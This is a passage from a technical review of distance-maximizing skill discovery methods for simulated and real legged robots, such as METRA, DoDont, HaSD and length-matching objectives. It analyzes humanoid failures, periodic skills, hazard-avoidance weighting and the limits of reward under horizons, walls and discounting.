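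The unrestricted score probably performed badly because it no longer has to add up to a displacement. CSF's latent steps, like LSD's, cancel when the robot returns to an earlier state, but an unrestricted network can give a positive score to every movement in a loop. The Ant could then rock back and forth in a different way for each code and be rewarded at every step. The ablation shows that the form of the score matters, though it doesn't confirm that the agents exploited it in this way. Two other variants, which based the score on a negative distance in latent space and so again penalized long steps, also performed badly.

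Later theoretical work supports the view that information alone is not enough. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two skills and an action called READ, which gives the agent a signal about its environment. The second skill always chooses its own label. The first chooses READ with probability 2s and a different label otherwise, where s can be anything from 0 to ½. An observer can always tell the skills apart, so every value of s maximizes the information objective, including s = 0, at which the agent never reads the signal. The result concerns exact maxima rather than what training would find, but it shows that perfectly distinguishable skills can leave the environment unexplored.

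In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, again including Eysenbach, ask why CSF's particular score works. They prove that, under certain assumptions, CSF's φ recovers the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation. They attribute this to the inner product together with skills that an ideal observer can tell apart. They argue geometrically that a latent step can follow z only if φ(s) and φ(s′) differ, whereas an objective based on single states pulls both points towards z, so they may collapse into one.

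In their experiments, a linear function of φ predicted the true state well on HalfCheetah, Ant and Quadruped. When the latent space was too small to hold the whole state, the prediction worsened but the skills still transferred well to tasks. So recovering the full state is not what makes CSF's skills useful, at least in those tests. The theorem also assumes that every change from one true state to the next has length 1, so it can explain how φ represents the directions an agent moves in, but not why the agent moves further.

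Chang and colleagues still relied on the Wasserstein account in 2026 for their symmetry-based version of METRA, and *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) explains the reward in the same terms. In that explanation, the policy lengthens its latent steps, and the Lipschitz constraint ensures that longer latent steps mean greater distance between states. The average limit weakens the link between latent steps and distance, because a long latent step may partly reflect how clearly a transition identifies its skill. But the policy still has an incentive to lengthen its latent steps. Once φ is fixed, METRA and CSF both reward the policy in proportion to its latent displacement along z, and neither penalizes it for going further.

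## Where the push to travel fails: a humanoid on the floor and repeated movements

METRA rewards displacement in latent space, so it makes a robot travel only if φ maps travel to that displacement. This failed in two lines of work from 2025. In one, a simulated humanoid learned to lie on the floor in different positions. In the other, researchers who wanted robots to learn repeated movements found that METRA gives zero total reward for a completed cycle. The two problems are related because steady walking is also a cycle when the state leaves out the robot's position.

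### A humanoid that lay down

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared their own method, FB-CPR, with METRA. FB-CPR learns from about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings, which steer the humanoid towards movements that people make. METRA had no recordings.

The humanoid has 23 joints and receives 69 action values, 30 times a second. Its state is 358 numbers for the height, positions, rotations and velocities of its body parts. All of them are relative to the humanoid's position and facing direction, so the state doesn't include its location on the floor. Episodes lasted 300 steps, or ten seconds. A fifth of them started from random falling positions and the rest from moments in the recordings. Training took 30 million steps.

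The researchers then tested each method on 45 reward-based tasks, 50 body poses to reach and 990 recorded motions to reproduce. ASE, an earlier method, combines a DIAYN-style skill objective with a reward for resembling the recordings. The researchers also tried ASE with METRA in place of DIAYN.

| Method | Average task reward (maximum 300) | Poses reached | Motions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
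| METRA | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| ASE with METRA | 38 | 24% | 56% |
| ASE with DIAYN | 106 | 22% | 40% |
| FB-CPR | 152 | 48% | 83% |

In every METRA run, with every setting the team tried, the humanoid fell over and lay still in different positions. Training still optimized the objectives well, so their values did not reveal the failure.

The plotted paths of the METRA humanoid show it staying in place, which is better evidence that it did not learn to travel than the zeros in the table. Even a humanoid that had learned to run in every direction might have missed most of the poses. The team expected METRA to do badly on the reward tasks too, because its own reward depends only on the first and last states, whereas those tasks give reward at every step. FB-CPR's underlying algorithm also scored zero on poses and motions when it had no recordings, so this body is hard to control without them.

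### Why lying down was enough

Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that lying still in different positions already counts as diverse behaviour, and nothing in the objective pushes the agent towards more complicated skills. They suggest that the original METRA humanoid walked because its set-up favoured locomotion. The humanoid saw a coloured floor through a camera, and φ had only two dimensions, so it could encode little besides the humanoid's position. They write that each joint is about equally easy to control in their own set-up, so the agent learns the simplest way to be diverse.

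Temporal distance suggests another reason for the floor postures. If the state omits the humanoid's position on the floor, steady walking only repeats the same poses, never more than half a stride, or perhaps 15 time steps, from the starting pose. Rolling from face down to face up may take longer than that, and a humanoid that then lies still stays as far from its starting pose as it has got. On this reading, the objective worked as designed, and the postures were among the most distant states the agent could find.

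To check their explanation, the team trained METRA again with a φ that received only the pelvis's velocity along three axes, and the humanoid moved off in many directions. The first φ could have used this velocity too, since it was part of the full state, but training had settled on postures instead.

In the second run, however, the latent steps over an episode add up to the difference between the final and initial velocities, as φ represents them, so the reward is not quite for distance. The agent gains reward by reaching a high speed in the direction of its code and loses it by slowing down again, so it keeps its speed and covers ground as a result.

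ASE with METRA also learned to move in different directions, but not as far as METRA with velocity alone. The recordings include a lot of walking and running, so the reward for resembling them can make up for a state that lacks position.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

METRA learned useful skills for a humanoid in the GenDa tests, so Tirinzoni and colleagues' study doesn't show that it fails on humanoids in general. The GenDa humanoid received state variables, which shows that camera images aren't essential. But its skills mostly failed when the starting point varied, and Tirinzoni and colleagues started their humanoid from thousands of different poses.

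A small latent space isn't enough either. The team tried eight sizes, from 2 to 256 dimensions, and found that 16 worked best, but the humanoid lay down at every size.

Several other settings differed from METRA's published version. The team replaced soft actor-critic with TD3, a related learning algorithm that doesn't reward random action. They also drew a new code every 150 steps, whereas METRA keeps one for the whole episode. Their settings table gives φ an output layer that rescales every latent vector to a fixed length. If the METRA runs used this layer, φ mapped all states onto a sphere, where no two could be further apart than its diameter. With a length of 1, the agent could cross that distance in three steps of the maximum size, and going further would earn it no more reward.

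A fair comparison would keep the body, starting states, learning algorithm and form of φ the same, and change only whether the state includes the floor position. If the humanoid walked when the position was included, the missing position would explain the result. If it still lay down, the difficulty of learning to balance would be the more likely cause. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that all existing unsupervised skill-discovery methods would fail in their setting, but METRA is the only one they tested on its own.

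### Why a completed cycle earns nothing

Suppose a point moves in a plane, with φ(s) = s and z = (−1, 0). It starts at (5, 0) and follows a circle of radius 5 around the origin. Halfway round, it reaches (−5, 0) and has earned 10. The second half brings it back to (5, 0) and costs it 10, so the total is

(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz = ((5, 0) − (5, 0))ᵀz = 0.

The result is the same for any code. A straight walk of the same length in the direction of z would earn about 31. Changing φ can't help, because φ always maps the same state to the same latent point.

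When every state variable is measured relative to the body, a stride is a cycle of this kind, because it ends in the state where it began.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports this problem in work on a humanoid meant to imitate 20 recorded motions, including walks, runs, sidesteps and punches, and to invent variations on them. The method first trains an encoder that gives each recording its own direction in latent space. The policy then practises with codes that match a recording and with codes drawn from the whole space.

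An attempt to build this on METRA required φ to map each recording to a straight line, with consecutive frames 1 apart. Suppose one walking cycle takes 30 frames. Frames 0 and 30 show the same pose, so φ must map them to the same point and cannot place them 30 apart, as the line requires.

The researchers considered two additions to the state:

- **Floor position.** This would distinguish one stride from the next. But joint angles and the other body variables have limits, whereas position on an open floor doesn't, so the agent could keep raising its reward by moving away in whatever style it liked. A punch thrown on the spot would still gain nothing.
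- **A clock.** This advances at the same rate for every movement, so the agent can't speed it up. After 100 frames, however, two recordings with perpendicular directions would be about 141 apart in latent space. If the agent moved from a pose in one to a pose in the other in a single step, it would far exceed METRA's limit of 1. In the team's experiment, jumps like this broke up the latent space and made training unstable.

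The method builds on DIAYN instead. DIAYN's reward depends on how well each state matches the code, so a humanoid that keeps repeating a stride earns reward at every frame. The method followed the recordings more precisely than FB-CPR's trained model on four of the five types of motion, although FB-CPR's motion looked more natural on four of the five. In a test that required the humanoid to reach goals while sidestepping or moving backwards, only the method built on DIAYN reliably kept to the required style.

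DIAYN does not reward distance travelled, which is an advantage for imitation. A walking cycle needs to match its recording, and making it as different as possible from everything else has no benefit.

### Rewarding the cycle itself

Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, changed the shape of the latent space rather than the state. Their method, PSD, selects skills by a whole number L and trains the robot to repeat its movement every 2L steps. φ also receives L, and training arranges the states of each cycle around a circle of diameter L:

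maximize E[‖φ_L(s_{t+L}) − φ_L(s_t)‖ − k‖φ_L(s_{t+L}) + φ_L(s_t)‖],

subject to ‖φ_L(s_{t+L}) − φ_L(s_t)‖ ≤ L and ‖φ_L(s_{t+1}) − φ_L(s_t)‖ ≤ L sin(π/2L).

The first term pushes states half a cycle apart to opposite sides of the circle. The second, with k = 0.5, keeps the circle centred on zero. The step limit lets the latent point turn by at most π/L at a time, so it must move round the circle evenly to reach the opposite side in L steps. After another L steps it is back at the start.

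With L = 20, a cycle takes 40 steps, and the target length for each latent step is 20 sin(π/40), or about 1.57. The policy's reward is exp(−10Δ²), where Δ is the difference between the actual step length and this target. A step of 1.57 earns 1, and one of 1.47 earns about 0.90. Standing still earns almost nothing, and so does a latent step twice as long as the target. The most a full cycle can earn is therefore 40, and exceeding the target doesn't add to it. In the experiments, an Ant with L = 20 completed about five cycles in 200 steps.

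PSD also widens its range of periods during training. If the agent earns more than 90 percent of the maximum reward at the shortest or longest current period, PSD extends the range at that end. If the agent later earns less than 40 percent there, PSD moves the limit back.

### Adding METRA's reward to PSD's

PSD doesn't reward a robot for going anywhere, so Park, Cho and colleagues tried combining it with METRA. At first they trained the two representations separately and added the rewards. All the skills collapsed into one movement with a short period.

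The researchers explain that METRA strongly favours the shortest possible period. Short cycles usually mean faster movement, which produces longer latent steps and more reward. But METRA rewards net displacement, not the number of strides, so a robot that covered more ground with long, slow bounds would earn more. METRA's formula has no term for cycle length, so the collapse shows only which movements earned these robots the most reward.

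To prevent the collapse, the team gave METRA's φ the period L as an extra input, and gave PSD's φ the direction code z. METRA's φ can then use a different scale for each period, so slow gaits are no longer measured on the same scale as fast ones. With these extra inputs, the Ant and a two-legged robot called Walker2D learned skills whose direction and period could vary independently.

Park, Cho and colleagues also tested PSD without METRA on tasks that require different rhythms. The robots had to clear unevenly spaced hurdles or keep moving while the friction of their feet changed. A second network chose among the learned skills. The table shows average scores over ten runs.

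| Task | DIAYN | CSD | METRA | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, hurdles | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Walker2D, hurdles | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 13.2 | 12.5 | 30.1 | 43.4 |
| Walker2D, friction | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

PSD had the highest average on all four tasks, but its results varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah with changing friction, the standard deviation was 19.1 for PSD and 13.1 for METRA. The researchers also added a reward for forward speed while training every method's skills, because PSD's own objective doesn't reward moving forward. The scores therefore suggest that learning a range of rhythms is useful, but they don't show that PSD can replace a reward for distance.

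PSD also learned cycles from camera images, but HalfCheetah learned only fast cycles, with a narrower range of periods than it had learned from state variables. The researchers suspect that the robot's height was hard to judge in the images, which would make slow, high jumps harder to discover.

### The same formula, different behaviour

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* also tests plain METRA, without recordings, on nearly the same humanoid that Tirinzoni and colleagues used. In this version, an episode ended as soon as the humanoid fell, so it couldn't collect reward by lying down. It did not learn to walk either, and its arms, legs and head moved independently and at random.

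| METRA humanoid | What φ received | If the humanoid fell | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original METRA tests | Images with a coloured floor | Episode continued | Travel in many directions |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues | Body state without floor position | Episode continued | Lying in different positions |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues | Pelvis velocity only | Episode continued | Travel in many directions |
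| *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* | Body state without floor position | Episode ended | Unstructured limb movements |

Only the two runs by Tirinzoni and colleagues are a controlled comparison, and they show that the choice of variables can determine whether the agent travels or lies still. Scaling may also matter. Tirinzoni and colleagues divided each variable by its typical spread, which in theory doesn't change temporal distance, but a network may learn more readily from variables that are large in its input. What the agent discovers early matters too, because φ learns from the agent's own episodes. If the agent has never walked, φ has no examples of walking to stretch out.

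Researchers often choose the variables themselves. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot to discover crawling, so they included body height in the part of their objective that rewards diversity. They list having to pick such variables by hand as a limitation of their method.

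## Steering or capping the distance: hazards, human guidance and real robots

A robot that has learned to travel may move in ways its owner wouldn't accept. Once φ tracks position, METRA rewards rolling across a room as much as running across it, and its objective doesn't put any part of the floor off limits. Since 2024, several teams have tried to steer these methods with videos, human preferences or language models. Others, working with real four-legged robots, have given the robot a set distance to cover instead of rewarding it for going as far as it can.

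### Rolling robots and marked floors

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained METRA on two simulated robots, Quadruped and Cheetah. Quadruped moved mainly by rolling. In another test, the researchers declared the left half of the floor hazardous, and METRA's robots spread over both halves. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* reports that a HalfCheetah trained with METRA flipped over more than half the time.

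The harm in these tests is hypothetical. A simulated robot doesn't break when it lands on its back, and the hazard zone was only an area the researchers drew for scoring. Entering it changed nothing in the simulation, and METRA had no information about it. The hazard tests therefore show that the objective doesn't account for such zones, which already follows from its formula. The rolling is more informative because the robot learned it in training. Rolling is probably easier to discover than running, and it still earns reward.

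### Eight videos as a measure of distance

Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, learns from short videos of what a robot should and shouldn't do. The standard set-up uses eight videos, four of each kind, although in the paper's abstract they mention fewer than eight. The videos contain only images, with no record of the robot's actions.

The first stage trains a classifier on pairs of consecutive frames. Its output, p̂(s,s′), lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 for pairs from the "do" videos and towards 0 for pairs from the "don't" videos. The second stage freezes the classifier and uses it as the distance d, since distance-maximizing skill discovery accepts any non-negative function:

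‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ p̂(s,s′) for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

If a running step scores 0.9 and a rolling step scores 0.1, φ can make the running step nine times as long, and the robot can receive nine times the reward for it.

This version learned slowly. The classifier affects the policy only through φ, so it has little influence until φ has adapted. In a test with Quadruped, the robot got worse at first and took a long time to stand up again. Kim and colleagues therefore restored METRA's limit of 1 and multiplied the reward directly:

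r = p̂(s,s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

This takes one extra line in METRA's code. Kim and colleagues derive it from the first version by dividing φ(s) by p̂(s,s′), but the step isn't exact because the divisor depends on both states, while φ(s) depends on only one.

The difference matters for movements that return to their starting point. Suppose φ is the robot's position in metres and z points east. A robot that runs 10 m east with a weight of 1 earns 10. If it then rolls back with a weight of 0.1, it loses only 1, so each lap earns 9 although the robot ends where it began. METRA's reward for the same lap is zero. The multiplied reward therefore no longer rewards only displacement, and a robot could in principle collect it by going back and forth. The robots in Kim and colleagues' main tests did travel, so they evidently didn't just repeat such laps.

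In the running test, the "do" videos showed a running robot and the "don't" videos showed random movements. The Quadruped trained with DoDont learned to run upright. It scored higher than METRA for running and covered more ground, so in this case steering it made it travel further. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in all directions. It still learned to run when the team cut the training set to one video of each kind.

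For the hazard test, the videos showed robots moving right and left. Kim and colleagues measured *safe state coverage*, which adds a point for each safe place the robot visits and subtracts one for each hazardous place. Robots trained with DoDont mostly stayed on the safe side and covered it well, but a version of METRA with a hand-written weight, 1 on safe ground and 0 on hazardous ground, did better.

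Videos were more useful when the rule was hard to write down. To discourage flipping, the team gave METRA a hand-written weight based on a score for running minus a score for flipping. On Cheetah this hindered running, because the body's normal movement sometimes triggered the penalty. DoDont learned to run without flipping from video examples of running and flipping.

The "don't" videos helped. When the researchers kept the weight from falling below 0.5, so that it could encourage good behaviour but hardly discourage bad, Quadruped took much longer to learn to run. They also tried adding the classifier's output to METRA's reward instead of multiplying by it. None of the versions they tried matched DoDont in the hazard test, though they suggest that careful tuning might close the gap.

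Even eight videos can take a lot of work to produce. To make the "do" videos for Cheetah and Quadruped, Kim and colleagues first trained expert robots for over two million steps with an ordinary task reward. They acknowledge that videos from the robot's own environment are not readily available in the real world. Each experiment also used only four random seeds.

### Scores from language models and labels for a few clips

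*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* presents FoG, which replaces the videos with a written description. FoG multiplies METRA's reward by a score for the state the robot reaches, usually 1 if the state is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. When the state is a list of numbers, a language model such as ChatGPT writes the scoring function. When the state is an image, FoG uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to check whether the image is closer to a description of a robot standing normally or of one flipping over. On an image-based Cheetah, METRA flipped in more than 70 percent of episodes and DoDont in more than 35 percent, while FoG flipped least and covered about as much ground. This test was harder for DoDont than Kim and colleagues' own because the images showed a coloured floor, and DoDont's classifier relied on the floor's colour rather than the robot's posture. Kim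 and colleagues had avoided this problem by using images with a plain floor.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of the robot's own behaviour instead of videos or language. A rater labels short clips as good, neutral or bad, and for most tasks 40 clips of 20 steps are enough. COLLIE then multiplies the reward for every other state by a weight between 0 and 2, which depends on how close that state lies to the labelled states in METRA's latent space. The method assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally acceptable, which is least true at the edge of a pit. In the experiments, the rater was a program that knew the rules. In a task that asked the Ant to keep to the north, METRA's safe state coverage was −1,426 and COLLIE's was 1,333, averaged over five runs. A version of DoDont, which trains an extra classifier, scored 1,307 with similar labels, so COLLIE's advantage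 over it was small on this task.

### Adding a reward for what people prefer

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, leave the distance alone and add a second reward. Their method, HaSD, shows a rater two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. A network r̂ learns to give each state and action a score that explains the answers. If σ¹ and σ² are the two stretches, the predicted probability that the rater prefers σ¹ is

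exp(Σr̂ over σ¹) / (exp(Σr̂ over σ¹) + exp(Σr̂ over σ²)).

With total scores of 3 and 1, for example, the network predicts that the rater will choose the first stretch 88 percent of the time. The robot's reward is then

r = α r̂(s,a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz,

where the second part is LSD's reward and α sets the weight of the preferences. Hussonnois and colleagues mostly used α = 0.2. They also trained a version that receives α as an input, so that a user can choose between variety and compliance after training.

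Their first test used a point moving in a round room with four hazard zones. After the agent had learned its skills, a second network with no information about the hazards chose among them to reach 1,000 random goals. The table gives averages over nine runs, where a higher cost means more contact with the hazards. SMERL is an earlier method that first maximizes a task reward and then looks for varied ways of earning it. Here it used the learned preferences as its task reward.

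| Method | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's safety cost was 44 percent lower than LSD's and it reached almost as many goals, but the robot still sometimes entered the hazards. SMERL was safer but reached far fewer goals.

In a second room with hazards, Hussonnois and colleagues tested five simulated robots. With a point robot and a racing car, LSD covered a lot of ground but scored badly on safety, and HaSD balanced the two better. With an ordinary car, a four-legged robot called Doggo and an Ant, LSD hardly learned to travel, so its hazard score was low. A robot can therefore get a low hazard score just by staying near its starting point. HaSD's behaviour on these three robots came mostly from the preference reward.

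The third test put a box in the room, and the simulated rater preferred behaviour that moved the box as far as possible. With every robot, HaSD moved the box to more places than LSD did. This shows that preferences can direct a robot towards an object, but it doesn't test restraint, because the rater was also rewarding distance. The rater did so in the hazard rooms too, where its hidden scoring rule rewarded distance from the starting point and subtracted points for entering a hazard.

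Only one experiment used human preferences. The researchers themselves judged 1,400 pairs in about an hour, and a model of their answers then served as the rater during training. The results were similar to those with the programmed rater. With only 40 comparisons, however, HaSD was about as badly aligned with the preferences as plain LSD.

Hussonnois and colleagues warn that a negative α can lead to skills "contrary to human value", and recommend keeping it positive. If r̂ is −1 in a hazard zone, α = 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from the robot's reward for each step there, while α = −0.2 adds 0.2. A model that has learned where people don't want the robot to go can therefore be used to send it there. DoDont has a similar weakness, since anyone could swap its two sets of videos.

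*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) uses labels for types of behaviour, such as running or jumping, instead of paired comparisons. It adds the resulting reward to a contrastive mutual-information method rather than to a distance reward.

### Matching a length on a real quadruped

Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, worked with ANYmal, a real four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. They objected that LSD and METRA reward a robot for moving as fast as it can under every code, which suits few real machines and leaves users no slow skills to choose from.

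Their solution restores the squared term that LSD removed from VIC's formula, while keeping LSD's constraint:

maximize −½ E‖(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) − z‖², subject to ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)‖ ≤ ‖s_T − s_0‖.

The latent displacement now has to match the code in both direction and length. For each step, the robot receives

r = 1/(1 + σe), where e = ‖N(φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) − z‖².

N is the number of steps in an episode and σ is a scaling constant. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when N steps like the current one would add up to exactly z.

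Atanassov and colleagues drew codes from a disc of radius 50 and used episodes of 300 steps. A code of length 50 therefore sets a target latent movement of 50/300, or about 0.17, per step. They chose this value because it was the most LSD achieved on the same task. A code of length 25 sets half that target. If the robot moves at 0.17 per step under that code, its projected total is 50 and the error e is (50 − 25)² = 625. Standing still gives the same error, so moving twice the target distance earns no more than not moving.

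In simulation, the team ran 1,000 random skills for each method and recorded the robot's average speed. Nearly all of LSD's and METRA's skills were fast, while the new method's speeds were spread much more evenly between 0 and 3 metres per second. Its longest journeys were as long as those of the other two methods, which is unsurprising since LSD's top speed set the scale. Its average journey was shorter, so it filled in the area near the start, which the other methods' robots only passed through on their way out.

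Slow skills also allow a robot to stop. Given a target position, simulated robots trained with LSD repeatedly overshot it. In another comparison, those trained with METRA did the same and eventually fell over. Robots trained with the new method slowed down and stayed at the target. A real ANYmal using this method reached two targets in succession without further training.

The target length doesn't strictly limit how far the robot goes. The constraint prevents latent distance from exceeding real distance, but real distance can be much larger. If φ halves every distance, a robot that covers 100 units matches a code of length 50 perfectly. Atanassov and colleagues acknowledge that every skill could cover a very large distance and still satisfy the constraint. They report that this didn't happen in practice, because their added penalties on energy use, jerky movements and collisions favored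 stillness over very dynamic motion.

When trained on the new objective without the extra rewards and penalties, ANYmal fell down, rolled around a little and covered almost no ground. Ending the episode whenever its body touched the floor was enough for it to learn to walk, although the full set of penalties made its gait more stable.

### Maximizing distance for only part of the state

In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, which also uses an ANYmal robot, the user splits the state into parts, such as position, turning rate, height and tilt, and chooses an objective for each. METRA suits position, which has no natural limit on open ground, while DIAYN suits quantities such as tilt, which a robot can't keep increasing.

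To compare the methods, the researchers trained robots to vary their position and turning rate, and measured how much the average of each differed between skills. All the methods used the same safety terms.

| Method | Spread of positions | Spread of turning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, both parts together | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| METRA, both parts together | 9.83 | 0.21 |
| DIAYN for each part | 1.36 | 1.81 |
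| METRA for each part | 8.84 | 0.27 |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 |

Only the mixed method does well in both columns, though it is the best in neither. This helped in a navigation task on rough ground, where the robot had to reach a point up to 15 metres away and face a given direction. A second network using the mixed skills reached the goal in 80 percent of episodes, compared with 30 percent for METRA's skills and 87 percent for a hand-tuned walking controller. The robot's body hit something in 1 percent of episodes with the mixed skills and 38 percent with METRA's. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

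The *style* term rewards the robot for keeping a stable posture, using little joint effort and touching the ground only with its feet. Its weight is one of the policy's inputs, so an operator can raise it to make the robot stand still or lower it to allow more varied movement. Separate penalties for exceeding the motors' limits always apply. Adding the style term reduced the share of steps in which a thigh touched something from 4.04 percent to 0.03 percent, and also helped the robot learn to follow its position codes more closely.

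The symmetry term had mixed effects. ANYmal is nearly symmetric from left to right and front to back, so training adds mirrored copies of each recorded movement, with the codes mirrored to match. The robot turned equally well in both directions with these copies, whereas it often favoured one without them. But training was no faster, and the parts of the state that used METRA often scored lower. The mirrored copies also stopped the robot from learning to lift a single foot.

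The researchers transferred the skills from simulation to the real robot, which could, for example, walk while tilting its body or turn while crouching. The safety terms were not enough in more complicated surroundings. When the team added the position of a 10 kg box to the objective, the robot rarely learned to walk up to the box and push it, and when it did learn to push, it often did so by colliding with the box forcefully. On ground with obstacles, it explored but didn't learn to avoid them.

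### Which remedies still reward going further

The effects on the reward are easiest to compare with φ held fixed. Suppose a robot moves in the direction of its code, and a step at full speed has a latent length of 1. The table shows its reward per step under four rules. The last rule uses the length-matching formula from *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, with the paper's σ of 10 and a target length of 0.5 per step. The other numbers are illustrative.

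| Rule | Standing still on safe ground | Half speed on safe ground | Full speed on safe ground | Full speed in a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METRA | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by 0.1 in a hazard | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Subtract 2 in a hazard | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Match a length of 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

DoDont, FoG and COLLIE multiply the reward, so the agent still maximizes distance on safe ground. In a hazard, this weakens the reward for travelling but doesn't turn it into a penalty. If the skill code points into a hazard zone, entering still earns slightly more than stopping at the edge, and crossing can earn much more if there is safe ground on the far side. This problem didn't arise in Kim and colleagues' test, because the hazard covered half the floor and had no safe ground beyond it.

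A weight of 0 removes the reward for entering an unwanted state, but it can also stop a robot from learning to move. When FoG gave flipped states a score of 0, Quadruped flipped in fewer than 20 percent of episodes but almost always stayed near the start. With a score of 0.1, it never flipped and covered much more ground. A robot that can't yet walk without falling presumably needs some reward for its clumsy attempts.

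An added penalty, such as HaSD's, can make a hazard worse than standing still, but the robot still maximizes its total reward, so it will enter a hazard if the gain outweighs the penalty. In the table's example, five steps through a hazard subtract 5 in total, and ten further steps on safe ground beyond it add 10. The robot would cross unless it could gain as much by going around.

Length matching is the only one of these rules that lowers the reward when the robot goes faster than its code specifies. However, the reward doesn't depend on where the robot is, so a robot walking into a pit at the specified speed earns the full reward until it falls. Length matching is also hard to learn from scratch, so *Divide, Discover, Deploy* starts training with METRA's reward and switches to length matching only once the robot's latent steps point roughly in the direction of its codes. The robot first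 learns to go as far as it can, and later learns to go only as far as its code specifies.

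## What limits the distance: horizon, walls, discounting and the learned scale

Even without length matching, the episode's duration, walls and the robot's top speed limit how far it can travel. Whether its objective is still "unbounded" depends on what the word means.

An objective may have *no finite maximum*, meaning the possible reward has no upper limit. It may have *no sufficient level*, meaning that going further always earns more until something outside the objective prevents it. It may also have a *moving target*, meaning the reward for the same behaviour changes during training. An objective can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a runner paid one euro per lap in a one-hour race can earn only a limited amount, but each extra lap still earns another euro.

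### METRA's ceilings

METRA limits each latent step to a length of 1. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz ≤ ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ‖z‖ ≤ ‖z‖.

An episode of T steps can therefore earn at most T‖z‖. With discounting, the total is at most

‖z‖(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = ‖z‖(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) < ‖z‖/(1 − γ).

The METRA paper doesn't calculate these ceilings, but they follow from its step limit. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and continuous codes of length 1, so the discounted total stays below 100 however long the episode lasts. Discrete codes for N skills are slightly longer, at √(N/(N − 1)). For Kitchen's 24 skills that is about 1.02, so a 50-step episode can earn at most about 51 before discounting.

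### An open plane and a wall

Suppose a point can move up to one unit per step, φ(s) = s, and z is a unit vector pointing right. With T = 50 and γ = 0.99, moving right at full speed on an open plane earns a total reward of 50 without discounting and about 39.5 with it.

If there is a wall 20 steps away, the point earns a total reward of 20 by the time it arrives, or about 18.2 with discounting. It earns nothing by staying at the wall for the other 30 steps. Turning back doesn't help, because the point loses reward as it moves away from the wall and at best regains it later, when it counts for less.

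Discounting also changes what the total measures. If x_t is the point's position along z after t steps, and x_0 = 0, then

Σ γ^t (x_{t+1} − x_t) = γ^(T−1) x_T + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) x_t,

where the first sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1 and the second from 1 to T − 1. The weights on the right add up to 1, so the discounted total is a weighted average of the point's positions during the episode. In a 50-step episode, the final position has 61 percent of the weight. In a 200-step episode it has only 14 percent, so getting far early matters more.

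A round trip of 25 steps out and 25 back therefore earns about 4.9 after discounting, instead of zero. Going out and staying there earns 22.2, so the agent still does better by not returning.

Discounting can also keep an agent from going around an obstacle. Suppose the only way past the wall takes the point back 20 units before it can go forward. Without discounting, the detour increases the return if the point ends up even one unit beyond the wall. With γ = 0.99, the retreat lowers the return by 18.2 and the later gains count for less, so the point has to get at least six units beyond the wall for the detour to increase the return.

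### Longer episodes and larger worlds

If the wall is D steps away, the point can earn at most the smaller of T and D before discounting. The table gives the undiscounted total first, then the discounted total.

| Steps per episode | Wall 20 steps away | Wall 100 steps away | No wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 / 18.2 | 50 / 39.5 | 50 / 39.5 |
| 200 | 20 / 18.2 | 100 / 63.4 | 200 / 86.6 |
| 400 | 20 / 18.2 | 100 / 63.4 | 400 / 98.2 |

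The wall or the end of the episode, whichever comes first, limits how far the point can get. METRA's reward has no finite maximum only if the plane is endless, time is unlimited and there is no discounting.

The horizon can also change which direction φ represents. Suppose φ has one dimension, and the agent can explore either a corridor 60 steps long or one 1,000 steps long. With 50-step episodes, it can travel 50 steps along either. With 200-step episodes, it can travel 60 steps along the first and 200 along the second, so φ represents the longer corridor. A nearby wall can have a similar effect, since 20 steps of open floor give less distance than a change of posture that takes 30. Park and colleagues exclude this effect by assumption in their comparison with PCA, and their experiments don't test it because each robot has a single episode length.

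Discounting doesn't make the robot slow down after a few hundred steps, even though the discounted totals level off near 100. The policy learns to choose each action by its rewards from the current state onwards, so the next step always counts in full. Discounting limits how far ahead rewards have much effect on that choice, and this window moves along with the robot.

The policy π(a|s,z) also doesn't take elapsed time as an input, so it generally can't learn to stop when a training episode would have ended. Park and colleagues saw this with LSD's point agents, which trained in 10-step episodes but kept moving towards distant goals when given 100 steps. The horizon therefore limits the reward in training but doesn't set a distance at which the trained agent stops.

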